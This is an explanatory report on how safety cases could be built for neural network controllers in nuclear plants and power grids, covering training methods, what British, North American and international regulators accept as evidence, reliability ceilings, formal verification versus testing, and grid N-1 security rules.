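# Safety cases for neural network controllers in nuclear plants and power grids: what proof and testing can establish

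## Neural controllers, the plants they would run, and safety cases

A neural controller is a trained neural network whose output sets or proposes the commands sent to a plant's actuators. Control engineers use "plant" for any physical system they want to control, here a nuclear reactor or a power grid. An actuator is the part that acts on the plant, such as the motor that moves a control rod or the power electronics that hold the voltage at a solar farm. The controller and plant form a closed loop because the controller bases its commands on measurements of the plant, and the plant's response to each command shows up in the next measurements.

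Anyone who wants such a network to move a control rod has to show that this is acceptably safe, often by making a safety case. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use in a stated environment. Making one for a neural controller is difficult because of how the controller is built. Engineers choose the network's size, training data and training procedure, and an optimisation algorithm sets its parameters. No engineer specifies how the network should respond to each situation, so engineers have to find out what the trained network will do, by mathematical proof where possible and by testing elsewhere.

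A hypothetical example is a neural network used as a load-following controller for a small pressurised-water reactor. Once a second, the network receives the measured power, the demanded power, the mean coolant temperature and the rod position, and returns a speed at which to move the control rods. Each layer multiplies its inputs by weights, adds offsets, and passes the sums through a simple function, such as one that replaces negative numbers with zero. With two inner layers of 32 units each, the network has 1,249 adjustable weights and offsets.

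### What the network would replace

The ordinary alternative has three. A proportional-integral-derivative (PID) loop takes the error *e*, the gap between demanded and measured power, and computes

command = K₁·e + K₂·(sum of e over time) + K₃·(rate of change of e)

with gains K₁, K₂ and K₃ that an engineer tunes once and then leaves alone. Engineers understand these loops very well near the operating point for which they tuned them. A reactor does not respond in the same way at half power as at full power, though, so one set of fixed gains is a compromise.

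Model-predictive control is more ambitious. At every step, a computer uses a mathematical model of the plant to search for the sequence of future commands that gives the best predicted result while keeping quantities such as temperatures and rod speeds within their limits. It applies only the first command, then takes new measurements and searches again. The limits appear explicitly in the optimisation problem, which is a great help to a reviewer. The drawback is that the optimisation must finish in time at every step. Lee, Roy and colleagues (2025) make this criticism in *Agentic Physical AI Toward a Domain-Specific Foundation Model for Energy Systems* and add that such controllers do not carry over from one reactor design to another. They describe nuclear control as stuck in "a 1970s paradigm" of plant-specific PID loops and hand-tuned supervisory logic. That description may be a little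 harsh, since they are arguing for a replacement.

A neural controller replaces the online search with one fixed calculation. It is fast, takes the same time at every step, and can respond differently in different regions of operation. But nothing in the calculation represents a limit on power or temperature. Any tendency to stay within these limits comes only from training, and a reviewer cannot find it by reading 1,249 weights.

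### How the weights come about

Imitation is the simplest way to train a neural controller. Engineers record what an expert controller (a skilled operator or an existing control system) did in many plant states, and an algorithm adjusts the network's weights to minimise the squared difference between its commands and the expert's. A well-known problem is that small errors compound, because a slightly wrong command moves the plant to a state the expert rarely visited, where the network has little data and errs more. Lee and colleagues raise a different objection. In a pressurised-water reactor, moving one bank of rods, two banks together, or two in sequence can all produce the same change in power. Training that penalises distance from one recorded answer treats the other good answers as mistakes. If the data contain several good answers, the squared error is smallest at their average, which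 may not be a good answer.

Reinforcement learning trains the network without an expert. The network tries commands and receives a numerical reward for the outcome (for example, the negative of the tracking error minus a penalty for rod movement), and an algorithm shifts the weights towards commands that received higher rewards. Nobody wants this trial and error on a real reactor, so it happens in simulation. Developing a controller this way can take several steps. In *Multistep Criticality Search and Power Shaping in Microreactors with Reinforcement Learning* (2024), the researchers used a physics model to generate data, trained a neural network on those data as a fast substitute for the model, and used the substitute in developing the controller. An error at any step can affect the controller's behaviour. Lee and colleagues, summarising earlier work, report that reinforcement learning tracks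 better than PID in simplified environments, but needs a lot of data and is sensitive to the choice of reward.

A neural controller can also approximate an optimiser. Engineers run a slow solver offline on many plant states and train the network to reproduce its answers. This is imitation learning with the solver as the expert, so engineers can get the right answer for any state they choose. But the best answer often lies exactly on a limit, such as a transmission line's full rating. Even a very small approximation error can then produce a command that violates it.

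Lee and colleagues' own controller doesn't fit neatly into any of these descriptions. They trained a compact language model, with 360 million parameters, to write rod commands, and judged it by whether a reactor simulator then reached the target power. As they raised the number of training scenarios from 1,000 to 100,000, the share of runs that ended within 1 percent of the target rose from 6 to 92 percent. At the largest size, about 160 of the 2,000 runs still missed, although no final power was off by more than 10 percent. Single-bank moves made up 95 percent of the model's executed actions, even though the training data balanced four families of move. Lee and colleagues think the model settled on the sturdier strategy, and they may be right, but the result also shows that a safety case can't rely on a description of the training data to establish how the controller behaves. They call the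 model only a "candidate decision component" for a larger safety architecture, since they tested a single-step task in simulation and did not address sensor faults or abnormal operation.

### The proposed jobs

The usual proposal for neural controllers in nuclear power is load-following, which means raising and lowering a reactor's output as demand on the grid changes. Most operators have preferred to run their reactors at full power. Load-following is difficult because xenon, a fission product that absorbs neutrons, builds up in the core for hours after a cut in power, so the right control rod position depends on the reactor's power over the preceding hours. Lee and colleagues trace neural control of nuclear plants back to at least the 1990s. The newer candidate is the microreactor, a very small unit for remote sites where a full crew of operators would cost too much. Many microreactor designs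 adjust power by rotating drums that sit around the core and carry neutron absorber on one side.

Grid tasks differ mostly in their time scale. Dispatch produces a list of set-points, typically every few minutes, for how much each generator should produce. Voltage control adjusts equipment across the grid to keep local voltages within their permitted band. Frequency control balances generation and consumption from second to second, since any mismatch shifts the frequency of the whole system. Security assessment determines whether the grid would survive the sudden loss of a line or a generator. A neural network used for security assessment only reports a result and does not control any equipment.

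An advisory tool is much easier to defend than one that controls equipment directly, because a person can disregard its output before anything reaches a motor. Argonne National Laboratory's plant-diagnostics tool is advisory. As of April 2025 it had not reached a commercial nuclear plant, according to a report on the technology site Slashdot. The distinction between advice and actuation is less clear when an operator has twenty seconds to approve a suggestion and has approved the last thousand, so a network that only proposes commands still counts as a neural controller here.

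### Control and protection

The controller keeps the plant where its operators want it. If that fails and the plant passes a limit, a separate protection system shuts down or isolates the plant, whatever the controller does. In a reactor, the protection system drops the rods into the core (a "trip"), and on a grid, relays open circuit breakers around a fault.

Engineers rate a protective function by its probability of failure on demand, the chance that it fails to act when needed. Suppose the illustrative controller drives power up to the trip level once in ten years, and the trip fails once in 10,000 demands. Multiplying 0.1 a year by 0.0001 gives one unprotected excursion in 100,000 years. A worse controller that reaches the trip level ten times a year raises the rate to one in 1,000 years with the same trip, so the controller's quality matters even with a good protection system. The multiplication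 assumes that the controller and the trip fail independently. If both read the same faulty power sensor, the product is of little use.

A runtime gate is on the control side of this divide. It is a simpler, checked component that tests each command from the neural controller and blocks or replaces unsafe ones before they reach the actuator. The gate should reduce how often the protection system has to act, but it does not replace that system.

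### How far deployment has gone

By late 2026 artificial intelligence was common in American nuclear plants, mostly for paperwork. IEEE Spectrum, as quoted in Slashdot's *How the US Nuclear Plant Fleet Is Leaning Into AI* (2026), reported that nearly all 94 US reactors had received an offer to bring AI into their operations that year and that most had accepted. The most prominent product is the Nuclear Industry Virtual Assistant, or NIVA, which its developer, Atomic Canyon (2026), made available across the North American fleet in August. It answers questions from industry documents and finds relevant operating experience, and a troubleshooting guide is in development. Axios' *The nuclear industry has a new AI tool* (2026) also describes a tool for working through large numbers of documents. Atomic Canyon's chief executive, Trey Lauderdale, does not expect AI to make decisions about plant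 operations in the short or long term, according to IT之家's *美国核反应堆开始陆续接入 AI*, a Chinese summary of the Spectrum report.

One experiment went further and let a reinforcement learning model move a control rod on a working reactor. Idaho National Laboratory's *Researchers achieve remote, autonomous power control of a research reactor* (July 2026) reports that the model worked in the control loop of PUR-1, a research reactor at Purdue University in Indiana. Computers in Idaho calculated movements of an auxiliary control rod and sent the commands over a cloud connection, which smoothed small fluctuations in power without anyone on site moving rods by hand. The reactor's own safety systems kept full authority throughout, so control was clearly separate from protection.

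The example is modest because PUR-1 produces enough power for about ten microwave ovens, according to Tomorrow's World Today's *U.S.'s Only All-Digital Nuclear Reactor Begins Advanced Testing*, and the task was to maintain steady operation rather than follow a changing load. Idaho National Laboratory published no running time or error figures with the announcement and did not specify that the model was a neural network. The American Nuclear Society's *Researchers demonstrate remote real-time adjustment of PUR-1 reactor* (2026) gives no such figures either. Purdue University hopes that staff in one distant control room could eventually monitor several small reactors, which would also require communications secure against attack.

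China's announcement the same month sounded larger but was at an earlier stage. ADANES, the Accelerator-Driven Advanced Nuclear Energy System, is a reactor concept, although Zaremba (2026), in *Can an AI Black Box Be Trusted to Run a Nuclear Reactor?*, presented it as an AI system for controlling reactors. Its core is subcritical, meaning that it cannot sustain a chain reaction without the accelerator. The Chinese Academy of Sciences released a technical road map for building AI into ADANES, as Zhang (2026) reported in *China unveils AI road map to advance intelligent nuclear energy systems*, and the facility meant to verify the engineering is still under construction. Citing the academy's Institute of Modern Physics, 孙 and 郑 (2026), in *我国首创人工智能赋能核能技术路线全球首发*, list five layers for the AI, from a common data source up to continual learning. They write that the reactor system is to go through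 proof of principle, engineering verification and demonstration before industrial use.

Another plan is PROMETHEUS, a project by Idaho National Laboratory and the chip maker NVIDIA to demonstrate an autonomous reactor driven by AI (POWER Magazine, *Nuclear Power Direct*, 2026). In fusion, researchers have already tried AI plasma control on a real device (gHale, *AI Framework for Safely Controlling Fusion*, 2026). People in the field disagree about AI's future role in power plants. Senior US government nuclear scientists think AI can replace humans there, according to 404 Media's *Atoms for Algorithms*. Zhao, an expert quoted in ANS's *Article considers incorporation of AI into nuclear power plant operations* (2025), said the industry will not let AI "take control" of reactors. None of these cases concerns a power grid, so they don't show how far grid operators have gone.

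### Claim, argument and evidence

Chris Ritter of Idaho National Laboratory said of the PUR-1 experiment that "the safety case is what makes this real", and explained that the reactor's safety controls took precedence. A safety case might use that argument, but a complete case has to state a claim, give the reasoning that supports it, and supply evidence for each step.

For the illustrative controller, a very small one might run as follows.

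- **Claim:** while the controller follows demand between 50 and 100 percent of rated power, with demand changing by at most 5 percentage points a minute, reactor power stays at or below 105 percent.
- **Argument:** the controller never withdraws rods when measured power is above 102 percent, and once withdrawal stops, power coasts up by at most 3 points.
- **Evidence:** a proof about the network's outputs for the first half of the argument, and simulations plus measurements at the plant for the second.

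The conditions in the claim are part of its operating envelope, the range of plant states, inputs and disturbances that the claim covers. The safety case establishes nothing outside that envelope, and even inside it, this simple case is incomplete because it assumes an accurate sensor without saying so. If the power sensor reads 2 points low, the controller may keep withdrawing rods until true power is 104 percent, and power could then coast to 107 percent, even though the proof about the network is still correct. A competent reviewer would return the case and ask for the permitted sensor error and evidence that the sensor stays within it.

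### Four words that people mix up

Verification checks whether a system meets its written requirements. Validation checks whether a system that meets them does what the plant and its users need. These two terms describe what the system is checked against, while "formal" and "empirical" describe how it is checked. A formal guarantee is a mathematical proof that a property holds for every case in a defined set, given a model and stated assumptions. Empirical validation is evidence from running the system, in simulation or in reality, on a finite number of cases. The next two sentences give an example of each for the illustrative controller, using invented figures.

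| Kind of statement | Example |
|---|---|
| Verification | The installed network meets the written requirement never to withdraw rods when measured power is above 102 percent. |
| Validation | A controller that meets the written requirements can follow this grid's real demand without driving the reactor towards a trip. |
| Formal guarantee | For every starting state and demand signal in the envelope, power in the reactor model stays at or below 105 percent for ten minutes, provided the power sensor errs by at most 0.5 points. |
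| Empirical validation | In 1,000 simulated changes of demand, the highest power was 103.4 percent. |

The last two rows are easy to confuse, but they support different conclusions. The 1,000 runs form a simulation catalogue, a finite set of scenarios on which engineers run and score a controller. They show how the controller behaved in those scenarios, but it may still fail in a case that lies between two of them. The formal guarantee covers every case in its set, including ones nobody thought to simulate. To obtain it, engineers need a sound verifier, a tool that never reports a false property as proved but may fail to prove a true one. If the verifier doesn't find a proof, the controller may be unsafe, or the verifier may be too imprecise to prove that it is safe.

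The proof in one row applies to a set of equations and the runs in the other apply to a simulator, so neither is yet about the reactor. The real plant has worn bearings, delayed signals and fuel that changes with age. The difference between the plant and the mathematical model used for proof or simulation is called the model-to-plant gap. If that gap is wide, even a flawless proof can fail to establish anything reliable about the reactor, and only measurements on the plant can show how wide it is.

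## What nuclear regulators accept as evidence

In Britain, inspectors at the Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) would judge the safety case for the illustrative load-following controller. British nuclear law mostly sets goals and leaves the method open. The company that runs the site has to show that it has made the risks "as low as reasonably practicable" (ALARP). That test doesn't rule out a neural network, but it doesn't specify what evidence would be enough for one. So inspectors have to start from their expectations for ordinary software, which are set out in ONR's *Computer Based Safety Systems* (2023).

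### Categories and classes

The UK's Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) treats safety functions separately from the equipment that performs them. Each function, such as stopping the chain reaction, gets a category from A (most important to nuclear safety) to C. The category depends on how often the fault that requires the function is likely to occur and on the radiological consequences. The equipment then gets a class, normally 1 for category A, 2 for B and 3 for C.

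Expectations are strictest for class 1 software. Its verifiers should come from an independent department, while for classes 2 and 3 it is enough that they didn't do the work they are checking. For static analysis, which examines source code without running it, a design review may be enough for class 3. For class 2, analysts may also trace how control and data flow through the program, and for class 1 ONR also expects formal inspections and a study of run-time errors.

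ONR calls a reactor trip a "safety system" because it only responds to faults. A load-following controller is at most "safety-related", because it does an operational job and also contributes to safety. The controller's class depends on the size of the hazard, what other independent systems back it up, and how much risk reduction the safety case requires from it, rather than on this label alone.

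In the earlier example, the controller drove power up to the trip level 0.1 times a year. ONR tells inspectors to consider applying the software guidance to a control system once the safety case relies on it failing less than about 0.3 times a year, so the builder would have to justify the 0.1. The builder could instead assume one such failure a year. With a trip that fails once in 10,000 demands, that would mean one unprotected excursion in 10,000 years instead of one in 100,000. If the plant can tolerate that, this safety case may well take the least work to justify for a neural controller, because most of the argument then rests on the trip. However, no operator wants a trip every year, and the builder still needs some reason to believe that the controller is no worse than assumed.

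### The ceiling on reliability claims

ONR limits the reliability that anyone may claim for a computer-based system. The figures below are probabilities of failure on demand for a protective function, and dangerous failures per year for a controller that runs continuously. ONR wants 95 to 99 percent statistical confidence in them. The last column gives the safety integrity level (SIL), which grades rigour from 1 to 4 in IEC 61508, the general standard for safety-related electronics.

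| Function and equipment | Usual claim | Best claim ONR will credit | Rigour expected at first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Category A, class 1 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 10,000 | SIL 4 |
| Category B, class 2 | 1 in 100 | 1 in 1,000 | SIL 2 |
| Category C, class 3 | 1 in 10 | 1 in 100 | SIL 1 |

The 1-in-10,000 trip in the example is therefore as good as a single computer-based system can get. A builder who offers no robust justification gets hardly any credit and can claim a failure probability no lower than about 0.3.

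The ceiling exists because software fails differently from simple hardware. Simple hardware mostly fails at random, so a second pump or relay helps a great deal. Software fails when certain inputs expose a fault that was there from the start, so two copies of a program that receive the same inputs fail together. Two different programs might do better, but ONR considers it an open question, despite much research, whether anyone can show that two complex computer systems fail independently. At Sizewell B, a British reactor, the protection had to fail no more than once in ten million demands. The designers reached that figure by multiplying 1 in 1,000 for the primary system by 1 in 10,000 for the secondary, and their argument relied on the secondary being simple hardware. ONR still expects a simple hardware system wherever the requirement exceeds the ceiling, although it will consider two dissimilar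 computer systems as a special case.

All of this applies at least as strongly to neural networks. Three copies of the illustrative network would produce the same wrong command, so voting among them would not catch the error. Three separately trained networks might make different errors, which voting could expose, but if they were trained on the same simulator they would share its mistakes.

ONR also wants the combined claim for several low-integrity, safety-related computer systems to be no better than about 1 in 10 when they contribute to the same fault sequence. Under this rule, a builder could not multiply a claim of 1 in 10 for the controller by 1 in 10 for a runtime gate behind it to get 1 in 100. To claim more for the gate, the builder would probably have to treat it as a safety system in its own right.

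### Production excellence

The British approach requires two sound "legs". One is production excellence, which is evidence that the supplier built the system well, from the first specification to the commissioned equipment. The supplier follows current software standards, runs a modern quality management system and tests every function. People who took no part in the specification or design validate the finished system against its specification. Further tests follow on site, and for a class 1 reactor safety system ONR gives twelve months as an example of how long they might last before active commissioning. If the assessment finds a weakness in the process, extra work must target it. Companies write their safety reports to this pattern. According to EDF Energy (2012), for example, a 2011 revision of one report, approved for the reactor vendor AREVA, added a section on both legs.

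A supplier could do much of this for a trained network by controlling versions of the training data, recording every training run and having a separate team test the result. The specification is harder, because ONR wants it to be unambiguous and comprehensive from the earliest stages. The specification for a PID loop can contain the control equation itself, but engineers can write down only some of the properties they want from the network, such as no rod withdrawal above 102 percent power, and training determines the rest of its behavior. ONR defines verification as checking each phase of the work against the requirements from the previous phase. Training produces 1,249 numbers, and engineers have no earlier requirement to check any individual number against.

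The same difficulty arises with ONR's coding rules, because they apply to code, and almost everything that matters about this controller is in its weights, which the code reads as data. The rules discourage recursion, interrupts and clever tricks, and they encourage small modules with one clear purpose. The program that runs the network would pass most of them easily, because it is a short, fixed sequence of multiplications and additions. ONR also prefers fixed-point arithmetic, which keeps a set number of binary digits after the point, unless floating-point arithmetic demonstrably contributes to safety. This rule could change the controller, because engineers usually train networks in floating point, and rounding the weights for installation gives a slightly different network. Any test or proof has to cover the rounded version.

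Test coverage is another measure that means little for a neural network. ONR expects off-site tests to run every line of code at least once, which running the network on a single input does. For class 1, it also expects the tests to address the different paths through the program. Each of the 64 inner units either passes its sum on or outputs zero, and with four inputs there can be up to about 1.7 billion combinations. This is a geometric upper limit, and the real number is probably much lower, but it gives an idea of what path coverage would involve even for a very small network.

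### Independent confidence-building

The other leg consists of independent confidence-building measures. A team independent of the supplier analyses the software, reviews how the supplier made it and assesses whether the tests were adequate, preferably using different methods from the supplier's. ONR wants the team to examine the finished product, because checks on an earlier version may not apply to it.

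An independent team can obtain the network's weights, write its own simulations, look for gaps in the training data and try to make the controller misbehave. Conventional static analysis won't help much, since it finds inconsistencies in source code and the source code here is trivial. The natural replacement is a sound verifier that proves limits on the network's output. ONR's guidance allows for this, but a new and unproven technique needs an especially comprehensive demonstration before anyone relies on it. The tool should also differ from the one the designers used, so if the supplier has already used one verifier to make up for a weak specification, the independent team would need another verifier or a sufficiently different method.

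Statistical testing seems to avoid these problems because testers don't need to know how the software works. They draw demands at random, in proportion to how often each kind occurs in service, and count failures. A neural network is no harder to test this way than any other system. ONR highly recommends the method as support for a reliability claim. About 46,000 tests without a failure support a claim, at 99 percent confidence, that the system fails on at most 1 in 10,000 demands (the section on simulation explains the arithmetic).

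ONR accepts statistical testing only for systems that act on demand, and a load-following controller acts all the time. Counting each load change as one demand would not solve this, because every test has to start from an identical state and no test may influence the next. On a real reactor, the xenon left by the morning's load change affects the afternoon's. A simulator can reset the xenon after each run, but then the tests no longer represent a day of operation. Whole days, each with its own random starting condition, might make better test units, but this would be a new argument and the builder would have to persuade ONR to accept it.

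If the independent team finds a significant number of faults, ONR requires the licensee not only to correct them but also to re-examine the production process for similar errors and repeat enough of the independent checks. In ordinary software, an engineer may be able to change three lines and argue that the rest is unaffected. Retraining can change all 1,249 of the network's weights, so earlier tests and proofs don't apply to the retrained network. Licensees should therefore freeze the network before the independent checks start and budget for doing them more than once.

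### Adelard's route map

ONR knows that its approach fits AI badly in places, and it has commissioned research on what to do. The latest result, *Route Map for regulating and deploying AI/ML systems* (2026) by the British safety consultancy Adelard, suggests that ONR consider replacing the two legs with claims, arguments and evidence about particular properties of a system. For the illustrative controller, the builder would argue directly that the network never withdraws rods above 102 percent power, and rely less on how well the supplier ran the project. Adelard leaves the details to future research and doesn't work through a neural network as an example.

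It does offer two scales for grading the risk. The first is based on autonomy. A system that only informs or advises rates low, one with limited control rates medium, and a fully autonomous one rates high. The second combines the effect of a failure on safety functions with whether ordinary monitors would notice the failure.

| | No effect on safety functions | Minor effect | Significant effect |
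|---|---|---|---|
| Monitors can detect the failure | Low | Low | Medium |
| Monitors can't detect the failure | Low | Medium | High |

A load-following controller backed by a strong trip system probably belongs in the middle column. If it withdraws rods at 104 percent power, a simple monitor can catch the error, and the risk is low. If it follows demand in a way that looks reasonable but slowly builds up an uneven xenon distribution, the monitor may not detect the problem for hours, and the risk is medium. The same controller can therefore fall in both rows, depending on the failure. Adelard left the frequency of failure out of the grading because it is hard to estimate, particularly for inputs unlike the training data, but a conventional safety case needs both how often a failure occurs and how severe it is.

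Adelard wants deployment to begin with systems that have little or no effect on safety, followed by systems whose failures the rest of the plant can reliably contain, such as a component with limited control over its outputs and hard limits around them. The illustrative controller with a runtime gate fits this description quite well. Under Adelard's proposal, fully autonomous systems would wait until regulators have tried their methods on limited control, and the risks may rule out AI altogether for some safety-critical uses.

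Adelard's timetable has three overlapping phases, of one to two years, one to five years and three to ten years. In March 2026 it judged that the nuclear industry was still early in the first. It expects regulators to accept the first low-integrity systems in the second phase and puts critical systems in the third. The second phase also includes changes to ONR's Safety Assessment Principles, on which all ONR's guidance is based, and Adelard wants additions on the role of training data. The current principles date from 2014. A revised edition is due in December 2026 but had not appeared by early October, so builders can't yet plan around any provisions on AI it may contain. ONR's software guide is also due for review in December.

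### The sandbox on image recognition

ONR has also tried out the argument on real proposals in a regulatory sandbox, where regulators and companies work through a planned use of a new technology before anyone applies for permission. ONR's *Regulatory sandboxing* (2026) describes a seven-month project that ended in March and covered two use cases. Both analysed images rather than controlling a reactor, and both used models that were trained on examples labelled by people (supervised learning) and that stop learning once in service.

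The weld inspection case came from Rolls-Royce Submarines and the company building Hinkley Point C. One network sorts X-ray images of welds into cleared and defective, and another sorts the defects into acceptable and actionable. A radiographer reviews every actionable defect but only a sample of the cleared images. The target is a 90 percent chance of detecting an actionable defect, at 95 percent confidence, which is the current industry standard. Detecting 29 representative defects without a miss would be enough by the usual calculation. The developers trained and tested the models only on images of defects, so the test can't show how often the system would raise a false alarm on a sound weld.

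The waste case, from Sellafield and Nuclear Restoration Services, involved two networks. The first would watch video of falling sludge drops, estimate how runny the sludge is and advise an operator how far to fill a storage skip. The preliminary target was two correct answers out of three drops, and the developers had not yet created the training data. The second would pick out particular items for separation by radioactivity, and a gamma detector that uses no AI would check its choices. This second network detected about 80 percent of the items, while the existing manual process makes no misconsignment errors.

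For each case the participants drafted a mock safety case with three main claims: the requirements are sufficiently defined, the system meets them at the start, and it continues to meet them. They found "no fundamental reasons" why the concepts would be incompatible with existing regulation. ONR cautioned that the information was limited, that the outcome would depend on detailed design, and that the report is not a formal regulatory position. When ONR announced the findings in May 2026, it said the project had demonstrated that a wider range of AI uses "can be pursued safely" under the existing framework. That goes somewhat further than the report supports, because nobody had yet built a complete safety case for any of the systems.

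The three claims apply directly to a neural controller, as do several findings. ONR notes that an AI system's behaviour cannot always be fully defined in advance, and that incomplete requirements leave a risk assessment without a clear reference point. It also wants a method for deciding which later changes require new validation. The evidence applies less well, because a radiographer can re-examine a weld and one misread image doesn't affect the next, whereas a controller's errors feed back through the closed loop.

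According to ONR's summary of its wider research, researchers have so far found no suitable way to assure safety where an AI failure would have significant consequences. But ONR sees signs that the right architecture, with AI working alongside other technology, may allow an adequate demonstration of safety in some applications.

### Other regulators and the standards

The Canadian and American regulators take a similar position. *Considerations for Developing Artificial Intelligence Systems in Nuclear Applications* (CNSC, UK ONR and US NRC, 2024) sets out principles shared by the three agencies, but states that these are neither requirements nor guidance. If one agency accepts a system, the others don't have to. The paper sorts AI systems into four regions by their autonomy and the significance of their failure, and gives "AI-optimised control and protection algorithms" as an example for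 the most demanding region. In that region, people may not be able to check an output in time, so either the AI has to work properly or something more robust has to cope when it doesn't.

The three agencies write that no method exists to quantify the failure probability of an AI component, so it is hard to give a neural network controller any figure in the reliability table above. They also write that most AI systems are too complex for testing alone to give significant assurance of their safety. That is surely right for large models, but it is less obvious for a network with four inputs and 1,249 weights, and the agencies don't distinguish by size. They object to testing *alone*, which leaves room for proof, and they expect that better methods of analysis may come in time. For now they favour the simplest technology that will do the job, and conventional components that keep the AI's outputs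 within a safe range.

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) has its own AI strategic plan for fiscal years 2023 to 2027. CNSC, UK ONR and US NRC describe its aims as building an AI-proficient workforce, keeping up with the technology and ensuring safe use in the activities the NRC regulates. These are goals for the agency, so an applicant can't use them as acceptance criteria. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) has published a report on deploying AI in nuclear power. ONR summarises it as a broad introduction to current uses, data, lifecycle management and explainability, and cites it to show that there are few operational examples, particularly where AI supports safety-related functions. In spring 2026, the IAEA was still preparing a document on safety and security.

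The engineering standards don't fill the gap. IEC 60880 covers software for category A functions, and IEC 62138 covers categories B and C. IEEE 7-4.3.2 plays a similar role for digital safety systems in the US. CNSC, UK ONR and US NRC say that the existing standards were not written with AI in mind but remain a starting point, and that AI-specific nuclear standards are unlikely soon. They suggest a gap analysis, which means going through each clause, identifying those that can't apply to the AI component and proposing another way to manage the remaining risk. Both IEC 60880 and IEEE 7-4.3.2 have requirements for software tools, and a training algorithm is arguably a tool that writes the controller. If so, the builder would have to ask whether training can introduce a fault into the controller and whether anyone can check the controller by other means.

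### Protection logic as a comparison

Conventional trip logic shows what a strong case looks like. Suppose four sensors each report whether power is above the limit, and the reactor should trip if at least two report that it is. An engineer can check all 16 combinations of readings by hand and confirm that the logic trips the reactor in the correct 11. Real protection logic also has timers, maintenance bypasses and signals that stay on until someone resets them, so its behaviour also depends on past events. Analysts have checked such logic for nuclear safety cases using a model checker, a program that explores every state the logic can reach. It either establishes that a requirement holds in all of them or produces a sequence of events that violates it.

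This works because the logic has a manageable number of states and each part has a written specification. For class 1 systems, ONR also expects engineers to translate the installed machine code back into a form they can compare with the specification, and suggests that they might prove the two equivalent. Doing this for the neural controller would recover its 1,249 weights, but there is no specification of what those weights should be. Checking every input is also infeasible. If each of the four measurements has 16 binary digits, there are about 18 billion billion combinations, and a computer that checked a million a second would need more than half a million years. A verifier for networks therefore has to check whole ranges of inputs at once.

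Nuclear regulators are already familiar with formal methods. The common position on safety-critical software shared by regulators in several countries, available from ONR, has a chapter on them. A licensee with a proof of the trip logic still needs evidence about sensors, wiring and breakers. The right-hand column of the table is inferred from the regulators' positions, since none of them has issued a ruling of this kind for neural controllers.

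| Evidence | Conventional software | Neural controller |
|---|---|---|
| Separate protection system that works whatever the controller does | Accepted | Accepted, and likely to carry most of the case |
| Hard limits on outputs, enforced by conventional components | Accepted | Accepted in principle; the credit depends on the case for the limiter |
| Records of good design, quality management and version control | Accepted as one leg of the case | Only in support, because they don't show what the weights do |
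| Static analysis of the source code | Accepted, and expected for class 1 | Only in support, because it covers the code that runs the network |
| Simulation and other dynamic tests | Accepted as part of both legs | Only in support |
| Statistical testing | Accepted in support of a reliability claim, for systems that act on demand | Untested, because the controller runs continuously |
| Operating experience | Accepted in support | Only in support, and in doubt after retraining |
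| Formal proof about logic or code | Accepted | Untested for proofs about a trained network |

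## What grid regulators and operators accept as evidence

Grid authorities usually judge a controller as part of the whole system, and accept it if the system would stay within its limits after something breaks. This makes a neural controller easier to get approved for a grid than for a reactor, because nobody has to explain how the network arrives at its commands. But the rules were written when controllers were simple, and don't cover some of the ways a trained network can fail.

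### Security against the loss of any one element

Engineers call the central rule N-1. A grid with N elements in service, such as lines, transformers and generators, is N-1 secure if it can lose any one of them without overloading the others, pushing voltages out of their permitted range or becoming unstable. Operators have to meet the rule before anything fails, because a line can trip in a tenth of a second and its power shifts to other lines at once.

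Suppose three identical lines bring 1,500 MW into a city, and each can carry 700 MW. With 500 MW on each line, all three are well within their capacity. If one line trips, the other two have to carry 750 MW each, which exceeds their capacity, so the N-1 limit for the three together is 1,400 MW. A neural dispatch controller that had learned only to keep each line below 700 MW could send 1,500 MW, and every measurement would look normal until a line tripped.

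An N-1 study tests the loss of each component on its list, but only from a few starting states that planners choose, such as a winter evening peak and a windy summer night. Control rooms repeat the check on the current state of the grid, and North American standards require this at least every 30 minutes. A neural controller that changes set-points every four seconds would issue 450 commands between checks 30 minutes apart, so the grid may no longer be in the state that was checked when the next line trips. Ordinary controls also change the grid's state between checks, but engineers can usually predict by how much.

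A bigger problem is that N-1 lists are organized by physical equipment. Suppose the illustrative load-following reactor supplies 300 MW of electricity. If its controller causes a trip, the grid loses one generator, which operators already plan for. In Britain, they prepare for a sudden loss of up to 1,800 MW. But if ten such reactors run the same trained network and a dip in frequency triggers the same error in all ten, the grid loses 3,000 MW at once. An ordinary N-1 list doesn't include this event because the reactors appear on it as separate elements. The rules can cover shared causes (planners already study the loss of two circuits on the same towers), but someone would have to add a failure of the shared network to the list.

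### Studies, tests and special schemes

The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC) writes the reliability standards that grid companies in the United States and much of Canada must follow. Its planning standard, TPL-001, requires a simulation study every year. Planners remove each element in turn, then simulate harder cases, such as a fault combined with a stuck circuit breaker. After losing one element, they generally can't rely on disconnecting customers to save the rest of the grid. If the simulated grid fails, the planner must write a corrective plan, which might involve a new line or a different operating procedure.

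The stability studies must include the automatic controls that affect the area, so planners would have to simulate a neural voltage controller. They would see how it responds to the events they study, but the standard gives them no reason to examine the neural network further.

A study depends on accurate models, which NERC covers in separate standards. MOD-026 and MOD-027, which NERC has been merging and extending, require owners of larger generators to check their voltage and power control models against measured behaviour. The original versions normally required this every ten years. MOD-033 requires planners to compare the model of the whole system with real operation at least every two years. Under the original MOD-026, an owner who changes a voltage control in a way that alters its response has 180 days to send revised model data or a plan to verify the model. That deadline is reasonable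 for a control that is retuned once a decade, but a company that retrains its network every month could be six versions ahead of the planner's model without missing it.

To connect a new power station or large battery to the grid in Britain or the EU, the owner must get permission first to energise the equipment, then to operate it provisionally, and finally to operate it without a time limit. During this process, the owner supplies a model, simulation results and test results. In a typical British test, engineers feed the controller a false frequency signal that falls by 0.5 Hz over ten seconds and measure how much extra power the plant delivers.

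A neural controller could pass this test as easily as a PID loop, but engineers would learn less from the result. They know the PID loop's equation, so a good response to a fall of 0.5 Hz is decent evidence of a good response to a fall of 0.4 Hz. For a neural network, they need a separate reason to believe that it responds similarly to falls between the sizes tested.

Some automatic schemes get special scrutiny because they protect the grid by disconnecting parts of it. For example, a scheme might trip a power station within a fraction of a second when a certain line fails, so that the remaining lines don't overload. NERC calls these remedial action schemes, and its standard PRC-012 comes closest to a nuclear-style review. Before a scheme enters service, its owner has to describe it to the reliability coordinator, the body that oversees a wide area of the grid. The coordinator normally has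 four months to review it, and the owner has to resolve any reliability problems the coordinator identifies. The planning coordinator evaluates the scheme again at least every five years.

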